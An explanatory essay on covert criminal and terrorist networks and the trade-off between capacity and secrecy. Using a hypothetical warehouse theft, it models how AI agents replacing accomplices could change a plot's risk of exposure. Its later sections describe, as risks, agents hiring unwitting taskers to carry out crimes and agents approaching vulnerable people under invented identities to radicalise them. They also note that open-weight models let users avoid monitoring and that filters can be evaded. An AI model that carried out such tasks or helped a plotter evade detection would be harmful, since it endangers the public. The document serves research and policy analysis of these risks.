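# How AI agents change the trade-off between capacity and secrecy in covert groups

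## Covert groups, their accomplices and the risk of exposure

A covert network, also called a dark network, is a set of people who work together while hiding what they do or who belongs to the group. Researchers have applied both terms to drug traffickers, terrorist cells, executives who fix prices and Britain's militant suffragettes. Such groups need people to get things done, but any of those people may give the group away. Sociologists and criminologists have studied this problem for more than a century, assuming that the work needs people. AI agents, software systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now weaken that assumption.

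Suppose a woman plans to steal a lorry-load of laptops from a warehouse. While she works alone, nobody else can reveal the plan, but she can't carry it out because she has no lorry licence, doesn't know when the laptops arrive and has nobody to sell them to. She recruits a driver, who makes the theft physically possible. He also knows about the plan, has her messages on his phone and may be arrested next week for something else. She then recruits a warehouse clerk, who knows the delivery dates and can open the gate. The clerk is more useful to the plan than the driver but also more dangerous to it, because the police will question the warehouse staff first.

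By the time the plot has ten members, it includes a lender, a man who knows buyers, a bookkeeper, a lookout and three people to carry boxes. The tenth member, one of the carriers, saves the others perhaps ten minutes, but if he has heard the whole plan, he can betray as much of it as the bookkeeper can. Three people form three pairs and ten people form forty-five, and each pair that talks adds another chance for something to go wrong. The planner could tell the carriers nothing until the night itself, but then they couldn't rehearse, and she would have to reach them all at once if the delivery moved to another day.

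### The trade-off and its terms

Exposure is any event that lets outsiders learn of a plot or of a member's part in it. The ties that help a covert group act also increase its risk of exposure, a tension known as the efficiency-security trade-off. *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* (Manzi and Calderoni, 2026) describes how drug-trafficking organisations become more efficient by coordinating and sharing information, which makes them easier to detect. They become more secure by recruiting people they trust and dividing up what each one knows, but this limits their size and flexibility. Some researchers describe the same trade-off in terms of how a group's members are connected. *Criminal organizations exhibit hysteresis, resilience, and robustness by balancing security and efficiency* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2024) explains that a group communicates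 quickly when most members are in direct contact, whereas a group in which few members are in direct contact is less likely to be brought down entirely when the police catch one of them.

"Covert" is a matter of degree. Crossley, Edwards and colleagues (2012), in *Covert social movement networks and the secrecy-efficiency trade off*, point out that Osama bin Laden published videos of himself and kept only his location secret. Their working definition is narrower and fits the plots relevant here. Members commit illegal acts, must hide the details from the authorities beforehand, and afterwards try to stay anonymous to all but a select few.

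A lone actor plans and carries out an attack without accomplices or direction from a group. They give up nearly all the efficiency that other people could provide, in return for having no accomplice who can inform on them. Crossley and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, "leaderless resistance", in which individuals or small cells share a cause but have no contact with one another, or only anonymous contact online. A cell may not know that the others exist, so it can neither betray them nor coordinate with them.

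### Where the idea comes from

In 1906, the German sociologist Georg Simmel argued that secret societies exist for protection, and that this protection depends on members trusting each other to keep quiet. Such trust is hard to justify. People show their energy or honesty over time through what they do, but a member who has kept quiet for years may still reveal the secret in a careless moment or a bad mood. Simmel therefore thought the protection was temporary.

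He also described groups that tried to limit exposure through their structure. The Omladina, a Czech secret order that came to light in a trial in 1893, consisted of "thumbs" and "fingers". Each thumb chose four fingers, who knew one another but none of the other fingers. Only the first thumb knew all the other thumbs, and every instruction began with him. An arrested finger could name only a few people, but the secrecy of the whole membership still depended on the first thumb, who could have named every thumb in the order.

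In 1981 the sociologist Bonnie Erickson defined a secret society as "a persisting pattern of relationship which links participants in secret activities". Oliver, in the review *Covert networks* (2014), still considers this in many ways the best definition. Erickson also argued that secret societies recruit through people who trusted each other before there was a secret. The usual example is the hijackers of September 11, 2001. Krebs, in *Uncloaking Terrorist Networks* (2002), traced many of their ties to school, shared flats, family and training camps in Afghanistan. But old friendships also connect people whom a careful organiser would prefer to keep apart. According to Crossley, writing for the research centre CREST, insiders' accounts suggest this happened in the Provisional IRA in the early 1970s, when the organisation tried to divide itself into separate cells but members of different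 cells often knew each other anyway.

In 1993, Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner used quantitative methods to study price-fixing in the 1950s among 40 American manufacturers of heavy electrical equipment, including General Electric and Westinghouse. They compared three conspiracies, in switchgear, transformers and turbines. Turbines were the most complex of the three products, and setting their prices required a great deal of information. According to the theory summarised in Open Science ASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"*, lawful businesses handle such complex work best when they decentralise it, while simple, routine work suits a hierarchy.

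The conspirators did the reverse. The turbine ring was the most centralised of the three, because complex decisions made in secret required top executives to meet face to face. Its members were less likely to be found guilty than those in the decentralised rings, but its top executives faced a higher risk, and in all three conspiracies the most central participants fared worst. A structure that protects a group can evidently still endanger the person at its centre.

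Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit gave the trade-off its standard form in 2007. They compared a drug-trafficking network with Krebs's map of the hijackers and argued that covert groups balance capacity and secrecy differently because they differ in "time-to-task", roughly how long a group can go before it has to act. Traffickers want to be paid soon and repeatedly, so they act often, which requires a great deal of communication and a structure that is easier to see. A group that pursues an ideological goal may prepare a single attack over a long period, so it can stay silent and leans towards security. Krebs's map seemed to fit this argument, since many hijackers on the same flight were more than two steps apart in the network.

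The contrast between political and criminal groups is less clear in practice. Crossley and colleagues object that political groups often have to act quickly too, because they must respond to their opponents and raise money, which the Provisional IRA did partly through bank robbery and smuggling. They add that almost all claims of empirical support for the trade-off in political networks relied on Krebs's study of a single operation. Manzi and Calderoni conclude that the evidence does not consistently support a divide between terrorists and criminals. Tests on larger sets of real networks have their own difficulties. The most useful part of the argument is probably its focus on timing, since how often a group must act is a better guide to its need for contact than whether its goals are financial or political.

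Crossley and colleagues also point out that nobody had spelled out who makes the trade-off between capacity and secrecy. Writers tend to describe covert networks as though somebody had designed them, but Oliver finds no evidence that members can see the whole structure, let alone adjust it. The driver in the warehouse plot, for example, is deciding whether to answer a text message, not how dense the network should be.

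### What accomplices supply

An accomplice is a person who knowingly helps with a plot. Most obviously, accomplices supply labour. *High Prices and Low-Level Conspirators*, a law-review article on price-fixing, observes that many criminal ventures would fail without subordinates, who carry out the crime day to day while the people at the top get the attention. Different kinds of labour also cannot replace each other. In Van Elteren and colleagues' model of criminal organisations, a venture is profitable only if someone fills every role, such as production, distribution and management.

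Expertise is scarce in covert groups. Krebs found that the 19 September 11 hijackers had associates who were not on the planes but supplied skills, knowledge and channels for money. Among the hijackers, the pilots had the rarest skills and a large share of the connections. Krebs considered this risky because losing a pilot would have taken away many of the group's ties and an ability it could not easily replace.

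A warehouse clerk brings a covert group access: a job, a key, a uniform, a reason to be in the building. People with lawful occupations often have such access. In *Legitimate strengths in criminal networks*, Morselli and Giguere (2006) studied such people in a drug-importation network that investigators had watched for two years. Most had nominal roles and contributed little to the network's structure. A plot therefore gains little from recruiting respectable people unless they have the specific access it needs.

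The last item is encouragement, which is easy to overlook because it produces nothing an investigator could seize. Crossley and colleagues, reviewing the case for dense networks, note that groups whose members know each other well more easily build solidarity, a shared picture of the enemy and a willingness to make sacrifices. A frightened plotter whose friends are also involved can talk to them about it and has something to lose by backing out.

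### How accomplices expose a plot

An accomplice may go to the police out of conscience, fear or resentment, or the police may recruit one as an informant. How much the police then learn depends on the group's structure. Crossley writes that in a dense network, a single informant gives access to a significant proportion of the members.

An accomplice who is arrested and questioned can also expose the group unwillingly. *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) starts from the fact that sharing information widely makes a group work better but gives each detainee more to reveal. How much detainees reveal depends on the authorities' resources and on what the law lets interrogators do. A group that expects harsh or skilful questioning therefore has reason to tell its members less.

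Even loyal members can expose a plot, because every exchange of information or goods may attract attention or be intercepted. Crossley concludes that messages and payments pass through more people in a decentralised group, so a structure that protects the leaders also creates more opportunities for interception.

Careless talk can also expose a group, and it requires no police work until somebody repeats it. In the United States, the hijackers made no friends outside their trusted circle and often let one man speak for the rest. Krebs interprets this as a way to prevent leaks. Few groups manage such isolation, and few would want to live that way for a gain as small as some laptops.

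Members also quit, and those who do keep everything they know but no longer have a stake in the outcome. Crossley sees a dilemma here as well. In a close-knit group, members watch each other and are less likely to defect, but anyone who does defect knows almost everybody. Looser ties reduce both the number of people a defector knows and the number who could hold him back.

That dilemma explains much of the disagreement over which structures are safest. Crossley and colleagues observe that researchers who expect sparse networks are thinking about the damage after someone is compromised, while those who expect dense or centralised ones are thinking about the chance that anyone is compromised at all. Accomplices affect both the damage and the chance. They can expose the secret, but they also help protect it, because they notice when a colleague drinks too much or starts to waver.

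Plotters who work alone can still be exposed. They may reveal their intentions or preparations to other people before an attack, which researchers call leakage, and may leave traces in shops, on cameras and online.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with little supervision. It breaks the goal into steps, works through them with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and tries something else when a step fails. As of December 2026, agents can search the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects, and they can work alone or in large teams. The strongest often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Robots can do some physical work, but a person who wants boxes moved out of a warehouse at night still needs somebody to move them. Many agents run on an AI company's computers,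 where the company can check how customers use them. Others use open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that people can run them on their own machines.

Suppose the woman with the warehouse plan uses an agent to look for buyers and keep the accounts. Two of the ten members she would have needed never hear of the plot, so they can't inform on her, confess under questioning, boast in a bar or quit, and she doesn't have to pay them. The clerk, the driver and the men with the boxes are as dangerous to her as before. Her instructions to the agent are a new set of messages, and a company may hold a copy, depending on where the agent runs. How does each source of exposure change when software does some of the accomplices' work?

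## How the trade-off is modelled, and what replacing people does to the model

Mathematicians and economists have written formulas for the trade-off between capacity and secrecy. Most of their models take a group of a given size and work out how its members should connect. They are hard to apply to the woman who hands her bookkeeping to software, because she changes the number of people in the group. A model of fixed groups is still the best place to start, since it shows exactly what the usual approach measures.

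### Scoring the shape of a group

Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, looked for the pattern of communication that best balances secrecy against efficiency. They treated a group as a graph, with a point for each member and a line between any two who communicate directly. Chuang and D'Orsogna (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism*, give the formulas. The first measures how easily information travels:

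I = n(n − 1)/T

Here n is the number of members and T is the total distance between them. The distance from one member to another is the smallest number of lines a message has to cross. T adds up the distances for all n(n − 1) ordered pairs, counting Anna to Ben and Ben to Anna separately. If everybody talks to everybody directly, every distance is 1 and I is also 1, its maximum. It falls as messages need more go-betweens.

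The second formula measures secrecy:

S = the sum of α_i × u_i over all members i

The term α_i is the probability that member i is the one the authorities find, and u_i is the share of the group that stays hidden afterwards. In the simplest version all members are equally easy to find, so α_i = 1/n, and

u_i = (n − 1 − p·d_i)/n

where d_i is the number of people with whom member i communicates directly, and p is the chance that any one of those links leads the authorities to the person at the other end. Finding member i always costs the group that member, and on average it costs p·d_i contacts as well. The best network is the one with the highest value of S × I.

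Suppose five people are planning something. In a complete network, they all talk to each other, so T = 20, I = 1 and everyone has four contacts. In a star, one organiser talks to the other four, who don't talk to each other. A message between two outer members takes two steps, which raises T to 32 and lowers I to 20/32, or 0.625.

| Network of five | I | S at p = 0.2 | S × I at p = 0.2 | S at p = 0.8 | S × I at p = 0.8 |
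|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Star | 0.625 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

When p, the chance that a link exposes someone, is low, extra contacts add little risk and make the group faster, so the complete network is better. At p = 0.8, finding one member of a five-person complete network exposes an average of 3.2 of the other four. In a star of the same size, the authorities find an outer member four times out of five, and that member can lead them only to the organiser. The star is slower, but it is better at this value of p because much more of the group survives. The two shapes are equally good at exactly p = 0.5 for any group of at least three.

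The star does well partly because the model assumes that exposure stops after one step. Police who reach the organiser through an outer member would presumably go on to find the other three, but u_i doesn't include this. Lindelauf and colleagues also considered a version in which well-connected members are easier to find, with α_i = (d_i + 1)/(2m + n), where m is the number of links, and in which a found member exposes every contact. The star of five then scores only 0.23, because the organiser has a 38% chance of being the one found, which exposes the whole group. A ring of five, in which each person is in touch with two neighbours, scores 0.27. For larger groups the best shapes are rings with some extra links, or wheels.

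Few real groups are likely to optimise like this. Chuang and D'Orsogna describe research finding that the cells behind attacks in Madrid and South East Asia grew denser as the attacks approached and did not seem to rearrange themselves for secrecy.

### Why the score fails for one person with software

The values of α_i add up to 1, so S describes the case in which the authorities have already found a member. It measures how much of the group survives that member's exposure and does not depend on how likely the exposure is.

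At p = 0.8, a star of ten people scores 0.42 and a star of five scores 0.34, only because one or two losses are a smaller share of ten. If the warehouse planner followed the score, they would recruit five more people to improve secrecy. Lindelauf and colleagues don't make this mistake, because they compare only groups of equal size, but such comparisons can't show what happens when a group has fewer accomplices.

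The formulas do not work for a group of one. There are no pairs, so I is zero divided by zero, and S is zero because nobody is left once the police find the only member. Adding the AI agent to the graph as a second point does not help, because the model would then count the software as half the group, and as a survivor when the police arrest the planner.

*A Game of Hide and Seek in Networks* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2019) presents a model that does include the chance of being found. Contrary to intuition, a larger group can be safer in this model. A leader designs a network and hides in it. An opponent who can see the whole network inspects one member, and catches the leader if she is that member or a direct contact. In a ring of n people, the chance of capture is 3/n. It falls to 2/n in the network that hides her best, where half the members form a connected core and each of the others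 is linked only to one core member. With ten people, the chances are 30% and 20%.

In this model, a larger group makes its leader safer because the other members serve as cover, which software does not provide. But the result assumes that the opponent gets only one look and that members never talk voluntarily. The model leaves out the main danger if plots fail mainly because an insider gives them away.

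### A formula for the chance of exposure

A much cruder formula can compare ten people with one person and some software. It is an illustration devised here with invented rates, and comes from no published study:

chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−(n·h + a)·t)

Here n is the number of people who know about the plot, h is the yearly hazard that each of them adds, a is the total yearly hazard from AI agents, and t is the length of the plot in years. A hazard is a rate, so with h = 0.1, one person has roughly a 10% chance of exposing the plot in a year. The expression exp(−x) is the probability of no exposure when the expected number of exposures is x.

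Ten people with h = 0.1 and no agents face a 63% chance of exposure within a year. One person without agents faces 10%, but can't do the work of ten. If agents do the other nine people's work and add a hazard of 0.3, through the records they leave and the people who can read those records, the chance of exposure is 33%, about half of what the ten people faced.

The agents could be considerably worse than that and still be worth using. Removing nine people lowers the yearly hazard by 0.9, so replacement is worthwhile over the same period as long as a is below 0.9. In general, replacing k people is worthwhile if a is less than k·h.

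A longer plot can undo the gain, though. If one person with a = 0.3 needs three years to do what ten people do in one, the chance of exposure is 70%, compared with 63% for the original group. The lone planner reaches 63% after two and a half years. For a three-year plot, the break-even value of a is about 0.23. The risk of exposure therefore depends heavily on whether agents let one person work as fast as a group or only let one person finish eventually.

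Replacing only some of the members appears to help less. In the warehouse plot, the agent replaces two of the ten members, the man who knows buyers and the bookkeeper. Eight people remain, so even if the agent adds no hazard, the chance of exposure over a year drops only from 63% to 55%. If the hazard the agent adds, a, is above 0.2, the planner would have been safer with the two men.

A group can use the gain to increase its capacity instead of its safety. Seven people using agents with a = 0.3 face the same 63% risk as ten people without them. If the agents do the work of twenty people, the group has far more capacity at the old level of risk. Police statistics might then show plots coming to light as often as before, even though the plots had become bigger.

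### Where the formula can go wrong

The formula assumes that each person's risk is independent, but often it isn't. If detection depends entirely on whether the police happen to be watching the warehouse that month, ten people run the same 10% risk as one, and replacing nine of them does not reduce that risk.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. People fall out with each other, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of members, so a group of ten may be more than ten times as risky as one person. But a planner who replaces all her accomplices loses their steadying influence, so her own h may rise, notably through leakage.

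The formula also assumes that the hazards stay constant over time. In practice, a plot is probably most exposed when its members recruit, buy things or rehearse, and less exposed in between. Members' incentives change too. *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, an article about when such theories deserve belief, discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of a "defectible" conspiracy, one whose members lose little and gain a lot by defecting. It explains that people should expect somebody to talk if the benefit outweighs the cost. A new reward or an offer of leniency can therefore raise h suddenly. The hazard from agents can also jump, for instance if the company that runs them starts to search its old records.

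Finally, some members are more likely to expose the group than others. Suppose the clerk's hazard is 0.3, the driver's is 0.2 and the remaining eight members share the other 0.5 equally. The total is still 1, but replacing the bookkeeper and the man who knows buyers now removes only 0.125, and the chance of exposure falls to 58%. Whether the software can replace the riskiest members matters more than how many it replaces. In this plot it can't replace them, because the clerk is there to open a gate.

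### Estimates of how often people leak

All of this depends on h, and good estimates of h are scarce. The best-known attempt concerns conspiracies of a very different kind. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would have come out long ago. With the letters used above, his formula for a group of constant size is

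chance of a leak = 1 − exp(−t·(1 − (1 − h)^n))

When n·h is small, the inner bracket is almost equal to n·h, and the formula becomes the one for a group without agents.

Grimes estimated h from three scandals that whistle-blowers exposed. PRISM, the US National Security Agency's surveillance programme, lasted about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it. In the Tuskegee study, US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for about 25 years. The FBI's use of unsound forensic science came out about six years after an insider began to complain. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of having leaked by the time it did, and calculated h from that. The yearly rates per person were 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ for PRISM, 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ for Tuskegee and 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ for the FBI, or between about four in a million and one in four thousand.

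Even at the lowest leak rate, a conspiracy can have only about 2,500 members if its risk of a leak is to stay below 5% for five years, and roughly 1,250 for ten years. Grimes concluded that lasting conspiracies probably survive because they are small, not because their members are unusually discreet.

The estimates are fragile, most obviously because they depend on uncertain head counts. For PRISM, Grimes used the entire NSA staff of 30,000, although he thought far fewer people knew about the programme. He chose the larger number because it lowers the estimated leak rate per person, which gives the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. For the FBI's discredited hair analysis, he used 500 forensic staff, but only 28 analysts were directly involved. Using 28 in the same calculation gives a rate of about 4.4 × 10⁻³, eighteen times the rate for 500.

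The choice of cases also creates a bias in the other direction. The Correspondent's *How long does it take for a conspiracy to come out* objects that the sample contains only conspiracies that came out, so nobody can tell how many stayed hidden. Grimes concedes that this may push the estimates up, but expects his cautious head counts to outweigh it. He may be right, but three cases are too few to tell.

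Readers of the journal found a mathematical error within days. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016) objects that Grimes used a formula for a constant leak rate in cases where the number of conspirators shrinks as they die. His curves therefore showed the probability of having been exposed falling over time, which is impossible because exposure can't be undone. In the same discussion, Martin Robbins objected to drawing a general rate from three numbers, one of them more than fifty times the other two, and the economist Richard Tol thought there were too few observations to support any conclusion. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest.

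*Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the faulty formula with one that adds up the changing hazard over time. The results for groups of constant size, on which the main conclusions rest, did not change. In those results, the inner bracket can never exceed 1, so even the largest conspiracy takes at least about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Grimes's figure of 3.17 years for a cancer cure suppressed by 714,000 people therefore reflects this limit as much as people's inability to keep a secret. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reused the lowest 2016 rate and stated explicitly that the model is "memoryless", meaning that a secret kept for ten years is as likely to be exposed as a new one.

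These rates don't belong in a model of a criminal plot, because they cover leaks from inside large, lawful organisations, whose staff mostly had no detectives looking for them, and they leave out discovery by outsiders. They do suggest that the invented h of 0.1 may be too high, since it is about 400 times the highest of them. If people leaked at the FBI rate, nine accomplices would add a hazard of only 0.002 a year, and replacing them with agents that added more than that would make the plot less safe. Agents are most useful to groups whose members are unreliable or closely watched, and much less useful to a planner with nine trustworthy friends.

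### Control and its paper trail

Some of the hazard that a member adds comes from running the group, not only from the member's character. Jacob Shapiro, a political scientist at Princeton, has used secret organisations' internal documents to study why they produce so much paperwork. In *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (2008), he notes that al-Qaida units in Africa filed detailed expense reports in the early 1990s, and that some leaders of the Indonesian group Jemaah Islamiyah made members account for their travel costs.

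Shapiro's explanation is that leaders and members want different things. People who are good at violence tend to want more of it than leaders find useful. Members in hiding also see less of the political situation, and small isolated cells come to value action for its own sake. Leaders respond by sending instructions, demanding reports and punishing disobedience, all of which create evidence for the authorities to find. In 2005, senior figures in al-Qaida in Iraq wrote to a cell in Ramadi, warning that people would turn against the group if the cell wasn't more careful about whom it killed. Shapiro could quote the letter because it had been captured, along with more than a million other documents from Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere.

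Shapiro, in *The terrorist's dilemma*, develops this argument at book length, and Shapiro (2013), in *Models of Terrorist Organization*, gives the mathematics behind it. A leader and an operative carry out two attacks, and they may disagree about the best target. The leader can send an order, at a security cost c, and can later punish disobedience, at a cost s. If the operative fears punishment enough to obey, and the leader would really carry it out, sending the order is worthwhile when

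c ≤ ρ(s + b(1 − δ(1 − ρ₂)))

Here ρ is the probability that the two disagree, b is what the right target is worth to the leader, δ is the weight of the second attack relative to the first, and ρ₂ is the probability that a replacement operative would disagree.

With b = 1, s = 0.2, δ = 0.5, ρ = 0.3 and ρ₂ = 0.2, the leader should accept a loss of security of up to 0.24. If the chance of disagreement is only 5% with the current operative and 3% with a replacement, the limit falls to about 0.04. A leader who trusts the operative's judgement has little reason to risk sending a message. When orders or punishments do too much harm, or members disagree too strongly with the leader, members do as they like. One version of this resembles the leaderless resistance described earlier.

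An AI agent that reliably follows instructions would remove much of this problem. It wouldn't act on grudges or pad its travel expenses, so the planner would need fewer reports and no punishments. But software can't act on a plan that nobody has given it, whereas an operative who shares the leader's aims can guess what to do without being told. The planner would still have to give orders and check the work.

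### How enforcement shapes the group

Police methods also affect h, and groups can adapt to them. In *How to Organize Crime*, Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006) assume that members of a criminal group need some other leverage over one another because they can't take each other to court. In their model, a member gives someone else that leverage by sharing incriminating information about himself, such as his identity or whereabouts. This makes him more cooperative, but if the police catch the person who has the information, they catch him too.

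Their simplest example has four members. The group gains 1 for each member who gives somebody such a hold and loses 2 for each member caught. The police have a 1/4 chance of catching each of Ann and Bob, and a higher chance, β, of catching each of Carl and Dora. Ann and Bob should share information with each other, since nobody else is safer. Carl and Dora do better as a separate pair if β is below 7/16, the chance that the police catch at least one of Ann and Bob. If β is higher, both should confide in Ann or Bob, who become the hub of a hierarchy.

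When police watch everyone about equally, the group does best by splitting into pairs or sharing nothing at all. When they watch some members much more than others, the group organises itself around the members watched least. Baccara and Bar-Isaac conclude that if equal surveillance would lead a group to form pairs, the police can do better by ignoring one member and watching the rest equally. The group then builds a hierarchy around the ignored member, and that hierarchy works less well than the pairs would have.

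The results change if the police look for criminal activity, such as drug sales, and more active members are easier to catch. The best structure can then be a hierarchy whose central figure holds everyone's information and takes no part in the crimes. The authors think this fits the Mafia. Police can't look for criminal activity when a group's preparations are lawful, such as meetings, phone calls or flying lessons, so they have to choose which people to watch.

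Replacing members with AI agents hinders the police more when they trace a group from one captured member to the next than when they look for its activity. A planner needs no leverage over software and has no reason to tell it where she lives, so the chain of members leading to her gets shorter or disappears. The police then have to find her directly. Some of the group's activity, however, stays the same whoever organises it. A lorry-load of stolen laptops, for example, still has to reach buyers when a program keeps the accounts.

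## The case that agents free small groups from the trade-off

If a big plot is dangerous to its planner because it needs accomplices, software that does their work should let a small group attempt much more. Several writers on crime, terrorism and AI now expect this. The best historical support for their view comes from the bookmakers and loan sharks of 1970s New York.

### Why illegal businesses stay small

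The economist Peter Reuter found in *Disorganized Crime* (1983) that the markets for illegal gambling and loan-sharking were full of small businesses, many of them marginal and short-lived. To test American officials' long-held belief that the Mafia controlled these markets in many cities, he used police files, confiscated records, and interviews with police, prosecutors and criminal informants.

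Reuter set out the economics in the National Institute of Justice's *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1985). According to him, the police rank the people in an illegal trade by importance, and everybody in the trade knows that a minor figure can usually stay free by informing on a bigger one. An employee can tell the police about past deals and the next one, which makes employees "a major threat to the entrepreneur".

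Bosses can protect themselves, but every method has a drawback. They can split up the business so that few employees know them, which makes it harder to run. They can pay above the going rate for loyalty. They can frighten employees, but then they have to pay them more to accept the risk of being punished by mistake. Or they can hire relatives, who are limited in number. Employees are also wary of each other, so each wants more pay when more of them work in one place. Reuter concluded that illegal businesses keep their work groups small and give up economies of scale that a legal firm would enjoy. Paoli, in *The paradoxes of organized crime*, likewise argues that illegality does not inherently lead criminal businesses to grow large.

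Prosecutors can't offer an agent that keeps the books a shorter prison sentence in exchange for its cooperation. Reuter thought it unlikely that anyone could specialise in auditing illegal businesses, partly because the auditor would know so much about so many clients that one arrest would endanger them all. Software on the boss's own computer could do the job for one client without holding records on any others. Software on an outside company's servers would be less of an improvement, since that company might hold records on many clients, as the auditor would have.

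Agents don't lift every limit that Reuter describes. He thought the lack of outside credit was possibly the most important one. A lender can't trust an illegal business's books or sue if it doesn't pay, so the business has to grow out of its own profits. Agents don't make the business creditworthy, but they might help indirectly. Payments to workers, including compensation for risk, make up most of the cost of illegal goods and services, so a business that used agents to cut its payroll would have more profit to reinvest.

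Reuter was also writing about businesses that trade repeatedly and need customers, who can inform on them too. A group planning a single attack has no customers, so replacing its members with agents could remove a larger share of its risk of exposure.

### Motive without ability

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more worried about people who have never managed to organise anything. He argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, which seldom occur in the same person. People with the training to cause mass harm tend to have careers, self-discipline and a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill many people usually lacks the skill. Exceptions include Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Amodei thinks such cases become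 famous because they are unusual.

He fears that AI will break this link. A capable model could guide an unskilled person through a long, difficult process over weeks or months, answering questions and correcting mistakes the way technical support helps someone fix a computer.

A hypothetical example shows why the link between motive and ability matters. Suppose that in a population of ten million, 1,000 people want to cause mass harm and 10,000 are able to. If motive and ability were unrelated, we would expect one person to have both. If skilled people are only a tenth as likely as the average person to have the motive, the expected number falls to 0.1. Now suppose AI gives the ability to one in ten of the people with the motive. The number with both rises to about 100, a thousandfold increase, even though the number of people with the motive hasn't changed.

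One objection is that many known terrorists are fairly well educated. Amodei replies that if an attack takes high ability, only people with high ability will succeed at it, and they may not be typical of everyone who would like to try. He predicts that once attacks no longer take skill, many less able people who have the motive will start to act, as they already do in crimes that take little skill, such as school shootings.

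Amodei is less sure that they would see it through. He thinks the best objection is that a process lasting months may demand more patience than most disturbed people have, and may not appeal to them anyway. But motives change, ideological terrorists can be very patient, and a catastrophe need happen only once. He would bet against such attacks starting the moment they become widely possible, but he thinks the risk adds up across millions of people and several years.

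Amodei's essay says little about accomplices, but his argument also applies to them. A loner without skills could always look for a helper who had them. But if skilled people rarely want mass harm, almost everyone he approached would refuse, and some would call the police. The shortage of willing experts has therefore protected the public by keeping ability scarce and by making it dangerous to look for help. An agent with an expert's skills would remove both obstacles if it complied. Anthropic trains its models to refuse such requests and runs separate filters to catch what gets through, but Amodei notes that other companies are not required to keep such filters.

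### Raising the floor

Brian Fishman, who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorists and other dangerous organisations, thinks the focus on mass-casualty attacks has distracted from a more ordinary danger. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) expects AI, together with better robots and sensors, to let "ever-smaller groups of people" use targeted violence more effectively and from a distance. He co-founded Cinder, which sells safety tools to AI companies, and acknowledges a commercial interest in the subject.

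His argument depends on terrorists needing little from the technology. States hesitate to use a weapon that may hit the wrong target, because of the cost and the political fallout. Terrorist groups have often accepted imprecise weapons because they are willing to attack undefended places. Models well behind the best may therefore be good enough for them, including open-weight models that they can run without a company monitoring their use.

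Fishman compares this with AI's effect on programming, where it makes strong teams extraordinary but also turns mediocre engineers into good ones and lets people who aren't engineers build things. "Raising the capability floor is as revolutionary as blowing away the ceiling," he writes. Far more people are near the floor. He adds that AI also makes it easier for people who are not especially committed to act. This affects exposure too, because years of training or a long search for accomplices give a half-hearted plotter time to lose interest or get caught.

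Amodei's worst case is one person killing millions, most likely by biological means, while Fishman considers many small groups that each harm a chosen target for political effect. Fishman's scenario requires much less capable AI, so it could happen sooner, even if the safeguards on the best models worked perfectly.

### Three claims that often appear as one

Arguments for this view tend to combine three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

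Amodei and Fishman mostly claim that agents give one person the skills of a team. This claim doesn't depend on secrecy, and could be true even if the police were reading all the planner's messages. It requires agents that can do the work and a planner who can tell good work from bad without being an expert. It also assumes that the planner lacked skill rather than materials, physical help or nerve.

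The assumption about skill is the weakest of these. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) broadly shares the view that agents free small groups from the trade-off, but it points out that bomb-making manuals were easy to find for decades without sophisticated attacks becoming much more common, because carrying out an attack was harder than learning how. The paper argues that agents may narrow the gap between planning an attack and carrying it out, but that they have made the least progress in acting in the physical world.

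Kempkey and colleagues argue most clearly that agents remove people who might object, quit or inform. A manual can't answer questions, and any conversation with a human mentor might reach an informant or a wiretap. AI, they argue, combines the adaptability of a human guide with the security of working alone. The woman planning the warehouse theft might be safer with mediocre accounting software than with an excellent bookkeeper who might talk when drunk. For her to be safer, the people she replaces must have been a real danger to her, and neither the agent nor the company behind it can be likely to report her. In the formula from the previous section, a has to be smaller than k·h.

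A plot that nobody will carry out fails without any outsider hearing of it, so the power to object is easy to overlook. Amodei argues that autocrats are constrained by it, because they need people to carry out their orders and people will only go so far. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the seizure of power. An agent that does whatever it is told would remove this check, but an agent trained to refuse might be harder to persuade than a frightened relative.

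Other writers claim that agents make it easier to direct people. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines an agent that plans a crime and hires people through online job platforms to do the physical parts. A tasker, someone hired for a single job, may not know what the job is for. As evidence that agents can already hire people, Krook cites RentAHuman, a website where agents post jobs. In February 2026, an agent posted a job there to bring a cold Pepsi to a man outside a club in Barcelona. This shows that an agent can arrange an errand, but few crimes can be divided into errands this innocent.

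Agents might also recruit members. *When AI Agents Recruit*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, describes agents that could find people vulnerable to radicalisation, approach them under invented identities and keep up personal conversations with large numbers of them. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that AI could also help groups find and coordinate with partner groups. They have low confidence in this, because nobody has yet seen AI enable a kind of cooperation that was impossible before.

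Making strangers easier to direct helps a plot only if they do their jobs reliably and without much curiosity, and if the messages and payments don't lead back to the planner. The captured letters and expense reports that Shapiro discusses show how much evidence managing a secret organisation can create.

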